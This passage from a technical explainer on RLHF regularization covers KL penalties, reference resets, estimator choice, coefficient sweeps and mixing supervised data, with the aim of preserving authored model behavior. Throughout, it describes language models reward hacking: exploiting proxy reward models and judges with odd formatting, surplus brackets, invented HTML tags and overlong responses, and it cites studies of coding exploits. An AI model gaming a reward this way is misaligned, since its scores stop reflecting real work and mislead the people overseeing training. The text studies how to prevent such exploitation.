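Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and Geodesic's simulations show that this makes the outcome depend partly on chance. With small batches and large steps, runs from the same start ended with different mixtures of behavior, and some starts that were safe under the exact gradient led to hacking when the policy happened to sample hacking early. This variation between runs resembles what Feng and colleagues saw in admissions of failure.

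Geodesic Research stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. The toy model has three actions and one task, and each action has its own score, whereas a language model's responses all depend on shared weights. Geodesic writes in its research agenda that the field has not yet seriously tested how far a good starting point protects a model through later reinforcement learning.

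Experiments show that starting points have lasting effects, mostly on performance. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied one GRPO recipe to checkpoints from different training methods on three agent benchmarks. The gaps between them grew in some cases and narrowed in others, but never reversed. For an agent that plays the table game Klask, *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) found that starting from imitation reduced the share of games that ended with the agent's peg in its own goal from 34% to 13% when only goals earned reward, but had no detectable effect when a denser reward guided each step. With five seeds per condition, only a related increase in game length was statistically clear, but the pattern suggests that the starting point matters most when the reward gives little guidance. *EASE-KV* (2026) trained policies for allocating memory from two starting points and got similar accuracies,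 75.5% and 73.5%, which didn't reveal how differently the policies behaved. The first policy chose one setting 85% of the time, while the second chose a different setting 81% of the time.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference makes further improvement increasingly expensive as the policy moves away from it. Some developers therefore use reference resets, replacing the reference with the current policy at intervals. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the new reference is proportional to q(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where q is the original reference. The second round multiplies this by exp(r(y)/β) again, and after k rounds the best policy is proportional to

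q(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

A single run with coefficient β/k and the original reference has the same optimum. The following table applies this to the earlier example, in which the reference uses an exploit once in a thousand responses and the exploit earns a reward of 3 instead of 1. Every round uses β = 1.

| Round | Equivalent β in a single run | Exploit's share | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from SFT model (nats) |
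|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.6 |

A developer who tracks only the KL from the current reference sees less than half a nat in every round, even as the exploit becomes dominant. Developers who reset the reference should keep a copy of the SFT model and measure the KL from it too.

On this analysis, resets are only an indirect way of lowering the coefficient. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) present this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then show that it does not predict what happens in practice. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a proxy reward model. A larger "gold" reward model, which had also labeled the proxy's training data, judged how often the models' summaries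 beat reference summaries. Resets every 200 steps raised this win rate from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54% to 70% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model improved from 69% to 76%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at about 82%.

The smaller Pythia model achieved higher gold scores with resets than with any fixed coefficient the researchers tried without them. In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gave each round the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This beat a constant coefficient but still fell short of resets.

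In their explanation, the gradient grows at first after each reset, and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the proxy becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next round then starts where the proxy is more trustworthy, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region. The benefit therefore depends on continuing each round well after the reward has stopped rising, so resets require a lot of extra training.

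If the benefit comes from small gradients, a developer can train for them directly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks, where a small change such as odd formatting produces a large jump in the proxy reward. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which favors broad, flat regions over such peaks. The trainer estimates the extra term by computing the gradient, shifting the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again on the same responses and using the difference.

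The methods were compared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the figures are win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
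| KL penalty, resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than the ordinary penalty at two of the three sizes, so their large advantage in summarization may not be general. Gradient regularization did best throughout, and again on grade-school mathematics with a language model as the judge. On that task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a true accuracy of 1.9% without regularization, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Smaller models trained without regularization exploited the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers did not tune the KL coefficient for the mathematics tasks, so the comparison with the penalty is less certain. They add that gradient regularization could favor a region that is flat but wrong, and that their theory assumes continuous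 actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete.

Gradient regularization is a defense against reward exploitation. It has no reference model, so it does not preserve authored behavior that the reward does not score. A developer who also wants to keep that behavior would still need something like a KL penalty toward a demonstration-trained reference model.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy keeps the KL penalty but changes the behavior it preserves. In the formula, equally rewarded responses keep their original odds relative to each other through any number of rounds. In practice, policies drift. A fixed reference pulls them back, but a reset makes the drifted policy the new reference. If admissions of failure have fallen from 68% to 26% during a run, the penalty preserves the 26% rate after a reset, and the authored model no longer has any direct influence on training.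 Gold reward would not reveal this loss unless the gold model happened to score the behavior.

A compromise is to let the reference move while keeping it tied to the SFT model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the SFT model and the current policy, with weights α and 1 − α. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty toward a reference proportional to

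s(y)^α · c(y)^(1−α),

where s is the SFT model and c the current policy. With α = 1, the reference is the SFT model. With α = 0, it moves with the policy and the SFT model drops out.

The weight α also limits how far the reward can eventually take the policy. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the earlier reweighting and adds r/β to it in the exponent. If rewards stay fixed and every update reaches its optimum, the total approaches

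(r/β) · (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = r/(αβ).

The policy therefore settles where an ordinary run with coefficient αβ would, while resets have no such limit. In the exploit example with β = 1, setting α to 0.5 stops the exploit's share at 5.2%, but setting it to 0.25 lets the share climb to 75%. He and colleagues ran tests with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, which implies a long-run coefficient of only about 0.005. (The correspondence is rough because they rescale rewards in each batch.)

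The double penalty improved results in He and colleagues' experiments. Adding it to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the win rate over the SFT model on helpfulness from 81% to 88%, or to 90% when they also kept PPO's usual limit on the size of updates. Their full method, which turns the objective into a weighted form of SFT, averaged 92% across three tasks, compared with 85% for GRPO. They also report that the full method earns more reward for a given KL, but they measure its KL from the interpolated reference, so the result does not show how close the policy stays to its demonstrations.

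Their test of α is more informative about the anchor. As α fell, win rates rose and responses grew longer. At α = 0, the model began to exploit the reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked an end marker. Even a small weight on the SFT model seems to have prevented this.

### Testing a candidate reference

Because the penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its good conduct, the developer should test a candidate before training against it. Some tests should cover value questions, which call for a normative judgment and not only for facts. Demonstrations can affect a model's answers to these questions even when nobody wrote them with values in mind. For example, SFT on WildChat and SFT on Alpaca, two common datasets, give models different stances. The penalty acts on the whole distribution of responses, so the developer should sample many responses to each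 prompt, classify each as supporting, opposing or neutral, and decide whether those proportions are worth preserving. With 100 samples on a topic, a measured share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Testing for known exploits requires larger samples. If 3,000 responses contain no exploit, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, but in the example above an exploit that rare still takes over at β = 0.25. The developer can also write out an exploit and compute its probability under the candidate, though this misses other wordings of the same trick. The tests should cover many kinds of exploit, and they should be run on the candidate itself because model families differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In its SFT experiments, a tendency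 to hack spread to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. A few exploits left in the demonstrations may therefore do more damage to one reference than to another.

The candidate also needs testing on prompts unlike the demonstrations, starting with those planned for reinforcement learning. If the demonstrations are short conversations and the later tasks involve hours of tool use, the penalty will keep the policy close to whatever the SFT model happens to do with tools. Good behavior on familiar prompts is weak evidence of good behavior on unfamiliar ones. In another version of Geodesic's toy model, policies with different underlying motives had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, then behaved differently on new inputs depending on which motive was more common at the start. If a candidate fails on unfamiliar prompts, developers should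 add demonstrations for them before reinforcement learning, while the reference can still change.

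## Setting and checking the coefficient

A coefficient β that holds one policy close to its demonstrations may have almost no effect in another project, even with the same reference model. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings for InstructGPT with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, while values of 0 and 2 both did poorly. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, and some recent mathematics experiments use 0.5. These numbers are hard to compare because β converts nats into units of reward, and projects measure both differently. A developer should settle the units, then decide how to set β, then check what the training code penalizes before comparing values.

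### Settle the units

For a given reference, the best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues kept the scale constant by normalizing the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's responses. With β = 0.1, each nat of KL divergence then lowers the objective by a tenth of a standard deviation of reward.

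Many trainers also normalize rewards at every step, and the penalty's strength depends on whether they apply it before or after normalizing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that PPO-style trainers subtract the penalty from the reward and then normalize the result, which preserves the balance between the two. GRPO normalizes the reward alone and adds the penalty afterwards. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect on that balance as multiplying β by σ. If success earns 1 and failure 0, σ is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. A nominal β of 0.04 then acts like 0.02 at a 50% success rate and like 0.004 at 99%, so the penalty is weak on prompts where the policy almost always succeeds.

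Response length matters just as much, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, so a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The table shows the penalty for this drift at β = 0.05, depending on whether the code sums the KL over tokens or averages it.

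| Response length | Total KL (nats) | Penalty, KL summed | Penalty, KL averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 500 tokens | 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 tokens | 100 | 5 | 0.001 |

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the KL penalty, including β, averages 0.001 per token. For a 500-token response, the penalty is 0.5 if summed over tokens but only 0.001 if averaged. The objective and the formula for the best policy both use the sum. Summing also encourages shorter responses, because longer ones usually accumulate more divergence. Averaging is equivalent to dividing β by the response length, unless the code also divides the reward term by the length. GRPO's original loss divides both, which preserves their balance, but a training log may still show KL per token. A developer needs to know which convention another project follows before borrowing its coefficient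 or KL figures.

### Choose how to set β

The simplest method is to keep β constant. Lambert reports that practitioners have returned to a small fixed coefficient, or to none in many reasoning recipes; open-instruct, an open training library, uses 0.05. With a constant β, the penalty per nat of KL stays the same throughout training, so the policy moves far from the reference only where the added reward outweighs the penalty. It is harder to predict how far the policy will move in total. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them difficult to compare.

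Their solution was a controller that adjusts β to reach a target KL. After each batch it computes

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 · e).

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the measured KL is 15, β rises by 2%, the largest step allowed. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates. That was fast enough for the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, which ran for about 2,000 updates, but a run of a few hundred updates has less time to recover from a bad starting value. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Their continuations were only 24 tokens long, so 10 nats meant about 0.4 nats per token, roughly twenty times the drift per token in the 500-token example.

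A slow controller can also overcorrect. In an ablation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05 gained reward at first, then lost it midway through training. By then the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty outweighed the reward.

A more basic problem for authored behavior is that the controller lowers β whenever the KL is below target, even when there is no good reason for the policy to move further from the reference. In the earlier example, an exploit appears once in a thousand reference responses and earns a reward of 3 instead of 1. A target of 4.6 nats would drive β down to 0.25, where the best policy uses the exploit 75% of the time. With β fixed at 1, the best policy would use it less than 1% of the time.

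Instead of choosing the coefficient β, one can set a hard limit on KL. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, write the usual penalty this way, maximizing reward among policies whose KL from the reference is at most δ. When the limit binds, the best policy has the same exponential form as under the penalty, but δ determines β. Doubling all rewards changes the implied β but not the policy, so the same limit can be used across reward scales, though not across response lengths.

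A KL budget is normally an average over prompts, so the policy can stay within it while changing a lot on a few of them. If the policy always uses an exploit that the reference uses once in a thousand responses, the divergence on that prompt is 6.9 nats. An average budget of 1 nat allows this on about one prompt in seven if the policy matches the reference on the others.

Developers can roughly enforce a KL budget by stopping a run when it reaches the limit or by discarding runs that exceed it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller, tried initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded runs that finished above 20 nats, because in the researchers' experience larger KL values came with repetitive reward hacking.

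Ma and colleagues argue that any constraint tied to a fixed model eventually blocks progress. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on general prompts and on coding problems. With the ordinary KL penalty, KL and reward leveled off early. Without a penalty, reward rose and then collapsed as KL spiked. In their alternative, the reference model minimally corrects each response, and a supervised loss trains the policy to produce the corrected version. Reward and KL both kept rising with this method, without a collapse.

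This method suits a developer who wants stability and is willing to let the policy move far away. It is a poor substitute for a penalty that protects authored behavior, because it uses a correction only if the corrected response earns a higher reward than the original. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward, an honest correction will usually score lower, so the method discards it.

The remaining option is to change β on a schedule fixed in advance. Lowering β over time keeps the policy close to the reference during the early, noisy updates and allows larger changes later. In summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, this worked better than a constant coefficient but worse than reference resets. If training runs long enough to reach its optimum, only the final value of β matters. Raising β late in training is less dependable, because the penalty can rarely restore an authored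 response that the policy has stopped sampling.

A sensible default for keeping authored behavior is to use a fixed coefficient and stop the run if the KL exceeds a set ceiling. The coefficient discourages movement away from the reference model that earns little reward, and the ceiling catches runs that move much further than expected.

### Check what the code penalizes

Two trainers with the same β can apply different penalties because they estimate KL differently or put the estimate in different places. For a sampled response, let p be its probability under the policy and q its probability under the reference. Researchers commonly use three estimators, which John Schulman named in a 2020 note.

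| Estimator | Formula | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(p/q) | Equals the KL, though single values can be negative |
| k2 | ½ · (ln(p/q))² | Generally differs from the KL |
| k3 | q/p − 1 + ln(p/q) | Equals the KL, and single values are never negative |

Near the reference, k3 also varies less from sample to sample than k1. Training uses the gradient of the penalty, though, and an accurate estimate of the KL can have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes the true KL through both the log ratio of each response and the chance of sampling that response. When k1 or k3 is a term in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the log ratio.

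A trainer can compute the estimate as a plain number and subtract β times it from the reward, or add the penalty to the loss and differentiate its formula. Liu and colleagues compare the two by deriving how strongly each pushes down the log-probability of a sampled response. The correct weight is ln(p/q). Using k1 in the reward gives exactly this weight, as does using k2 in the loss, since the derivative of ½x² is x. Using k3 in the loss gives a weight of 1 − q/p.

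| Response's probability under the policy, relative to the reference | k1 in reward or k2 in loss | k3 in loss | k1 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | −4.6 | −99 | 1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twice | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A thousand times | 6.9 | 0.999 | 1 |

Putting k1 in the loss gives every response the same weight, so it has no effect on average. GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Its weight is nearly right when the policy is close to the reference, but it can never exceed 1. For an exploit that has become a thousand times more likely than under the reference, the weight is about a seventh of what it should be. For responses that the policy now almost never produces, the weight is too large in magnitude, and a rare sample can produce an enormous update. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same pattern, and the second proposes a combined estimator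 with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, whereas most code applies the estimators token by token. This makes k3 look better in ordinary text. If every sampled token is 2% likelier than under the reference, k3's weight is 0.0196, almost the same as k2's 0.0198. The ceiling on k3's weight matters at the few tokens that determine what kind of response follows, such as the first word of a refusal, and authored behavior often depends on those tokens. Even with k2, a token-by-token penalty in the loss counts each token's own log ratio but not the later divergence that the token leads to. A penalty summed over the response and placed in the reward covers both.

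Experiments support much of this analysis. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, training was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty. Both k2 and k3 in the loss restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference, with steadier rewards and response lengths. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which applied the estimators to whole responses, rare but extreme spikes in k3 derailed training, while k2 stayed stable. (Diffusion language models fill in the tokens of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.)

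Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient they tried, from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the loss was stable, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

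These scores measure ability, so they don't show which version better protects demonstrated conduct. In the same study, KL(reference || policy) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, so that policy probably dropped fewer of the reference's responses. The reference was the model before reinforcement learning, and the test questions were about mathematics and biology, so the finding may not hold for an SFT reference and prompts about conduct. A developer who wants to keep rare authored responses has some reason to try both versions.

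For speed, trainers often update the policy on responses from a slightly older version, which calls for a correction factor. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's correction already covers a penalty in the reward, but trainers who put the penalty in the loss commonly leave out the correction. Shah and colleagues find that with older samples, none of the usual versions of the penalty gives the exact gradient for whole responses. Even so, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

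A short test can catch the worst mistakes. It starts from a checkpoint that differs from the reference, gives every response the same reward, and trains for a few dozen steps. With no reward differences to learn from, a working penalty should steadily lower the KL. With k1 in the loss, the KL will not fall, however large β is.

### Run the sweep

Once the units and the code are settled, the developer can compare coefficients.

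1. **Hold everything else fixed.** The reference, reward scale, response limit, estimator and number of training steps should be the same in every run. The number of steps matters because policies approach their optimum slowly. On a simulated sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL. After 2 million samples their policies were still well short of it, and further training closed most of the gap.

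2. **Choose a range.** The formula for the best policy gives rough bounds. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and success earns 1, the best policy solves it more than half the time only when β is below 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. To keep the exploit in the running example rare, β has to stay well above the crossing point of 0.29. A first grid might be 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, plus a run at zero to show what the penalty contributes.

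3. **Run several seeds at each value.** Three are enough to discard bad coefficients but not to trust a good one. If one run in five loses the authored behavior, three seeds will all miss the problem about half the time, while ten will miss it about 11% of the time. The finalists deserve the larger number.

4. **Plot four quantities throughout training.** These are the proxy reward, the gold reward, the KL per response from the original SFT model, and adherence to the authored behavior. Adherence is the share of sampled responses that follow the authored rule, on prompts held out of both SFT and reinforcement learning. The standard for comparison is the SFT model's own rate on those prompts, which may be well below 100%.

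5. **Choose by adherence and KL, then by gold reward.** Set a floor for adherence and a ceiling for KL before looking at the results, and discard any coefficient for which a seed crosses either. Among the rest, take the one with the highest gold reward, and prefer the lower KL when two are close.

The KL ceiling is needed because adherence tests cover only the behaviors someone thought to test. A lower KL means the untested behaviors have changed less, but those changes could still be harmful. The proxy reward should not affect the choice of coefficient, but its curve is useful for diagnosis. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy. KL is worth logging even in the run with β = 0, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, as Lambert notes.

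A developer who compares coefficients only by task score will tend to choose no penalty. In the mathematics runs by Shah and colleagues, accuracy rose as β fell, and in their code-reasoning experiment the run without a penalty did best. Neither result shows how the penalty affects behavior that the score doesn't measure. In the penalty-free runs by Feng and colleagues, admissions of failure varied far more than puzzle-solving rates did. If no value in the sweep is acceptable, the developer has to repair the reward or add demonstrations.

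### Preview other values without retraining

Training a separate model for every coefficient takes a lot of compute. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shortcut that needs only the reference model and one model trained with a known β.

If the trained policy p has reached its optimum, p(y)/q(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Raising this ratio to a power λ gives exp(λr(y)/β), the factor for a run with coefficient β/λ. The best policy for that coefficient is therefore proportional to

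q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 2 previews a coefficient half as large. In the running example, the model trained at β = 0.5 uses the exploit in 5.2% of responses. Without further training, applying the formula with λ = 2 gives 75%, the same share as the best policy at β = 0.25.

The formula applies to whole responses, but the method approximates it one token at a time. Both models score every possible next token. The program adds λ times the trained model's scores to (1 − λ) times the reference's scores, turns the result into probabilities and samples a token. Running two models doubles generation time and memory.

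The researchers tested the approximation on Reddit summaries. They trained one model at β = 0.1, used it to preview coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at the same values. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The previews and the retrained models had similar win rates, even for coefficients well below 0.1, and both indicated that the original penalty was too strong.

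Very large values of λ produced poor output. On a task of rewriting arguments in natural prose, moderate values reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray text. The researchers recommend using previews to find promising coefficients and then retraining only with those.

To check authored behavior, a developer can run the adherence tests on previews at several values of λ and see roughly where the behavior starts to fade. Previews can miss problems because they only strengthen or weaken changes that training has already made. In a real run at a lower β, the model might learn an exploit that the existing model never sampled. The derivation also assumes the exponential formula, so previews are less trustworthy for models trained with GRPO, whose penalty leads to a different optimum.

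### A sweep with both outcomes measured: board games

Few language-model sweeps have reported reward and faithfulness to demonstrations together. An older example comes from games, where both are easy to measure. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with models trained to imitate human players and added search, which looks ahead for stronger moves. They used a KL term to keep the chosen moves close to those of the imitation model, then measured how often each version predicted the move a human actually made and how often it won.

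The chess and Go experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method in which raising one parameter keeps play closer to the imitation model, much as raising β does. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly.

| Strength of the pull toward the imitation model | Chess, players rated about 1100 | Chess, players rated about 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | 51.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
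| 10 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

Moderate search made the models both stronger and more human-like. At some settings, they won over 90% of games against the imitation model and still predicted human moves better than it did. With a weaker pull toward the imitation model, they predicted human moves worse than it did. The best setting for prediction also depended on the players being imitated. It was 5 for weaker chess players and 2 for stronger ones, perhaps because stronger players plan further ahead.

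The researchers found a similar pattern in a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, without messages. They used a new search algorithm with an explicit coefficient on the KL term. With a coefficient of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it beat search without a KL term by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction.

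The chess and Go results give a reason not to assume, when sweeping the coefficient for a language model, that the largest value gives the best adherence. An SFT model is an imperfect copy of its demonstrations, and a reward that matches the writers' aims could correct some of its errors. The games were favorable cases, however, because winning is an accurate reward and the human players were also trying to win. The experiments also applied the KL term during the search for each move, not during training, so they couldn't show whether changes to shared weights would damage behavior elsewhere.

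## Mixing supervised data into the reinforcement learning updates

A developer can also keep training on the demonstrations while reinforcement learning is under way. Every update then works on a combined loss,

L = L_RL + γ · L_SFT, with L_SFT = −E[ln p(y | x)].

The average is over prompts x and written responses y in the demonstration set, and p(y | x) is the probability the policy gives the written response. The mixing weight γ sets how much the supervised loss counts. L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, with or without a KL penalty.

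The KL penalty acts on the responses the policy currently produces to the reinforcement learning prompts. The supervised loss keeps training the policy toward specific written responses, including ones it has stopped producing. It can also use prompts from any source, so a run that rewards only mathematics can still train on demonstrations about contested political questions.

### How each term responds to a lost behavior

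Suppose the SFT model responds to an ambiguous request with a clarifying question 10% of the time and a direct answer the other 90%, and the demonstrations have the same proportions. Reinforcement learning then makes clarifying questions rarer. In the table, the pull is how strongly each term pushes the log odds of a clarifying question back up, before multiplication by β or γ.

| Share of clarifying questions | KL from SFT model (nats) | Pull from the penalty | Supervised loss | Pull from the supervised loss |
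|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as SFT model) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| One in a million | 0.11 | 0.00001 | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| One in a billion | 0.11 | 0.00000002 | 2.07 | 0.10 |

The penalty's pull weakens as the behavior's share falls, and it is almost zero once the behavior has gone. The supervised pull equals 10% minus the current share, so it is strongest when the behavior has gone.

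If the reward is 1 higher for a direct answer than for a clarifying question, the best policy with only a KL penalty at β = 0.1 asks a clarifying question about five times in a million. With only the supervised loss at γ = 0.1, it does so 0.9% of the time. Halving β cuts the rate under the KL penalty to about two in ten billion, while halving γ roughly halves the rate under the supervised loss.

Supervised data protects much less against exploits than the usual KL penalty does, because its loss averages over the written responses, which corresponds to the opposite direction of KL. A developer who worries about both problems therefore needs both terms.

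### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

The best-known early use of a combined loss mixed in pretraining text rather than demonstrations. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO, the model got worse at some language tasks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. They then used a variant, PPO-ptx, that also raises the probability of passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. For each small batch, the trainer computed the PPO and pretraining gradients in succession, multiplied the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8 and added the two. The KL coefficient was 0.02. The run used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, or about two million examples in all.

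On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any γ of at least 20 recovered the lost performance. Larger values lowered the reward, but human ratings hardly depended on γ. A value of 27.8 worked well at every model size up to 175 billion parameters.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. They used the pretrained model as the reference and raised β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reward fell sharply, and the regressions remained even though the reference was the model whose abilities they wanted to restore. A likely reason is that the penalty applied only to customers' prompts, few of which resembled the reading and translation tests. The pretraining text covered a much wider range.

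The experiment concerns abilities from pretraining, so it doesn't show that mixing in demonstrations would protect authored behavior equally well. Mixing in pretraining text might even weaken that behavior, because it pulls the policy toward ordinary web text, which seldom contains it.

### Using the SFT set instead

For authored behavior, the natural choice is to compute the supervised loss on the SFT set itself. Safety training shows what this adds. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, along with a KL penalty toward the SFT model. Adding the SFT set to their objective gives a quantity to maximize:

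E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d) − β · KL(policy || SFT model) + γ · E[ln p(y | x)].

Here r is the helpfulness reward, c is the harm score, d is the amount of harm allowed and λ is a fixed weight. The last average runs over the demonstrations.

The harm term applies only while average harm is above the limit, and any harmless response satisfies it, including a curt refusal to an innocent question. The demonstrations determine which harmless response the model learns to give. They can also keep the model giving careful explanations when those explanations don't affect the helpfulness reward.

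### Hybrids built for reasoning

Most recent work on mixing supervised and reinforcement learning tries to make models better at mathematics. The demonstrations are usually solutions written by a stronger model, and training usually starts from a base model that has never seen them.

Adding the supervised loss to the reinforcement learning loss often does harm. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, tried it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with about 46,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 40.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, saw a drop from 42.9 to 40.1 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues attribute the harm to gradient size. In the first 25 steps,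 supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations produced gradients about 30 times as large as those of reinforcement learning, so the supervised loss can outweigh the reward.

The result isn't universal. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, found that a plain sum beat reinforcement learning alone in a preliminary test. Their full method, also called SRFT, adjusts the weight of the supervised loss during training:

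weight = 0.5 · exp(−H),

where H is the policy's entropy. The weight is 0.5 when the policy is certain and about 0.18 when its entropy is 1 nat, so demonstrations count for less while the policy is unsure. SRFT also puts the demonstrations into the groups of responses that GRPO scores against one another. It averaged 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, and replacing the changing weight with a constant 1 lowered this to 55.1%. That constant is at least twice the largest weight the formula allows, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of adjusting the weight from the benefit of a smaller one.

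**Prefix sampling**, from Huang and colleagues, uses only the opening of a demonstration. One of the eight responses to each prompt starts with this opening, and the policy writes the rest. The opening covers 95% of the demonstration early in training and between 5% and 95% by the end. The reward for the finished response determines whether training reinforces the opening. To limit the large gradients, the trainer updates only on the 20% of the opening's tokens where the policy is least certain. Prefix sampling scored 51.8 on the six benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The score was 45.7 when the trainer updated on every token of the opening and 45.4 when it updated on none. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prefix sampling scored 37.6 with 450 demonstrations and 41.1 with the full set, compared with 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone.

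**Cooperative training.** BRIDGE, a method from Chen and colleagues, is designed to learn which supervised updates help increase the reward. It adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model. Each step updates the main weights with a weighted average of the supervised and reinforcement learning gradients, and updates a second copy of those weights with the reinforcement learning gradient alone. Training then adjusts the adapter to fit the demonstrations and to increase the first copy's reward relative to the second's. BRIDGE scored 49.9 on the 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the adapter's objective reduced the score to 40.3, about the same as the plain sum.

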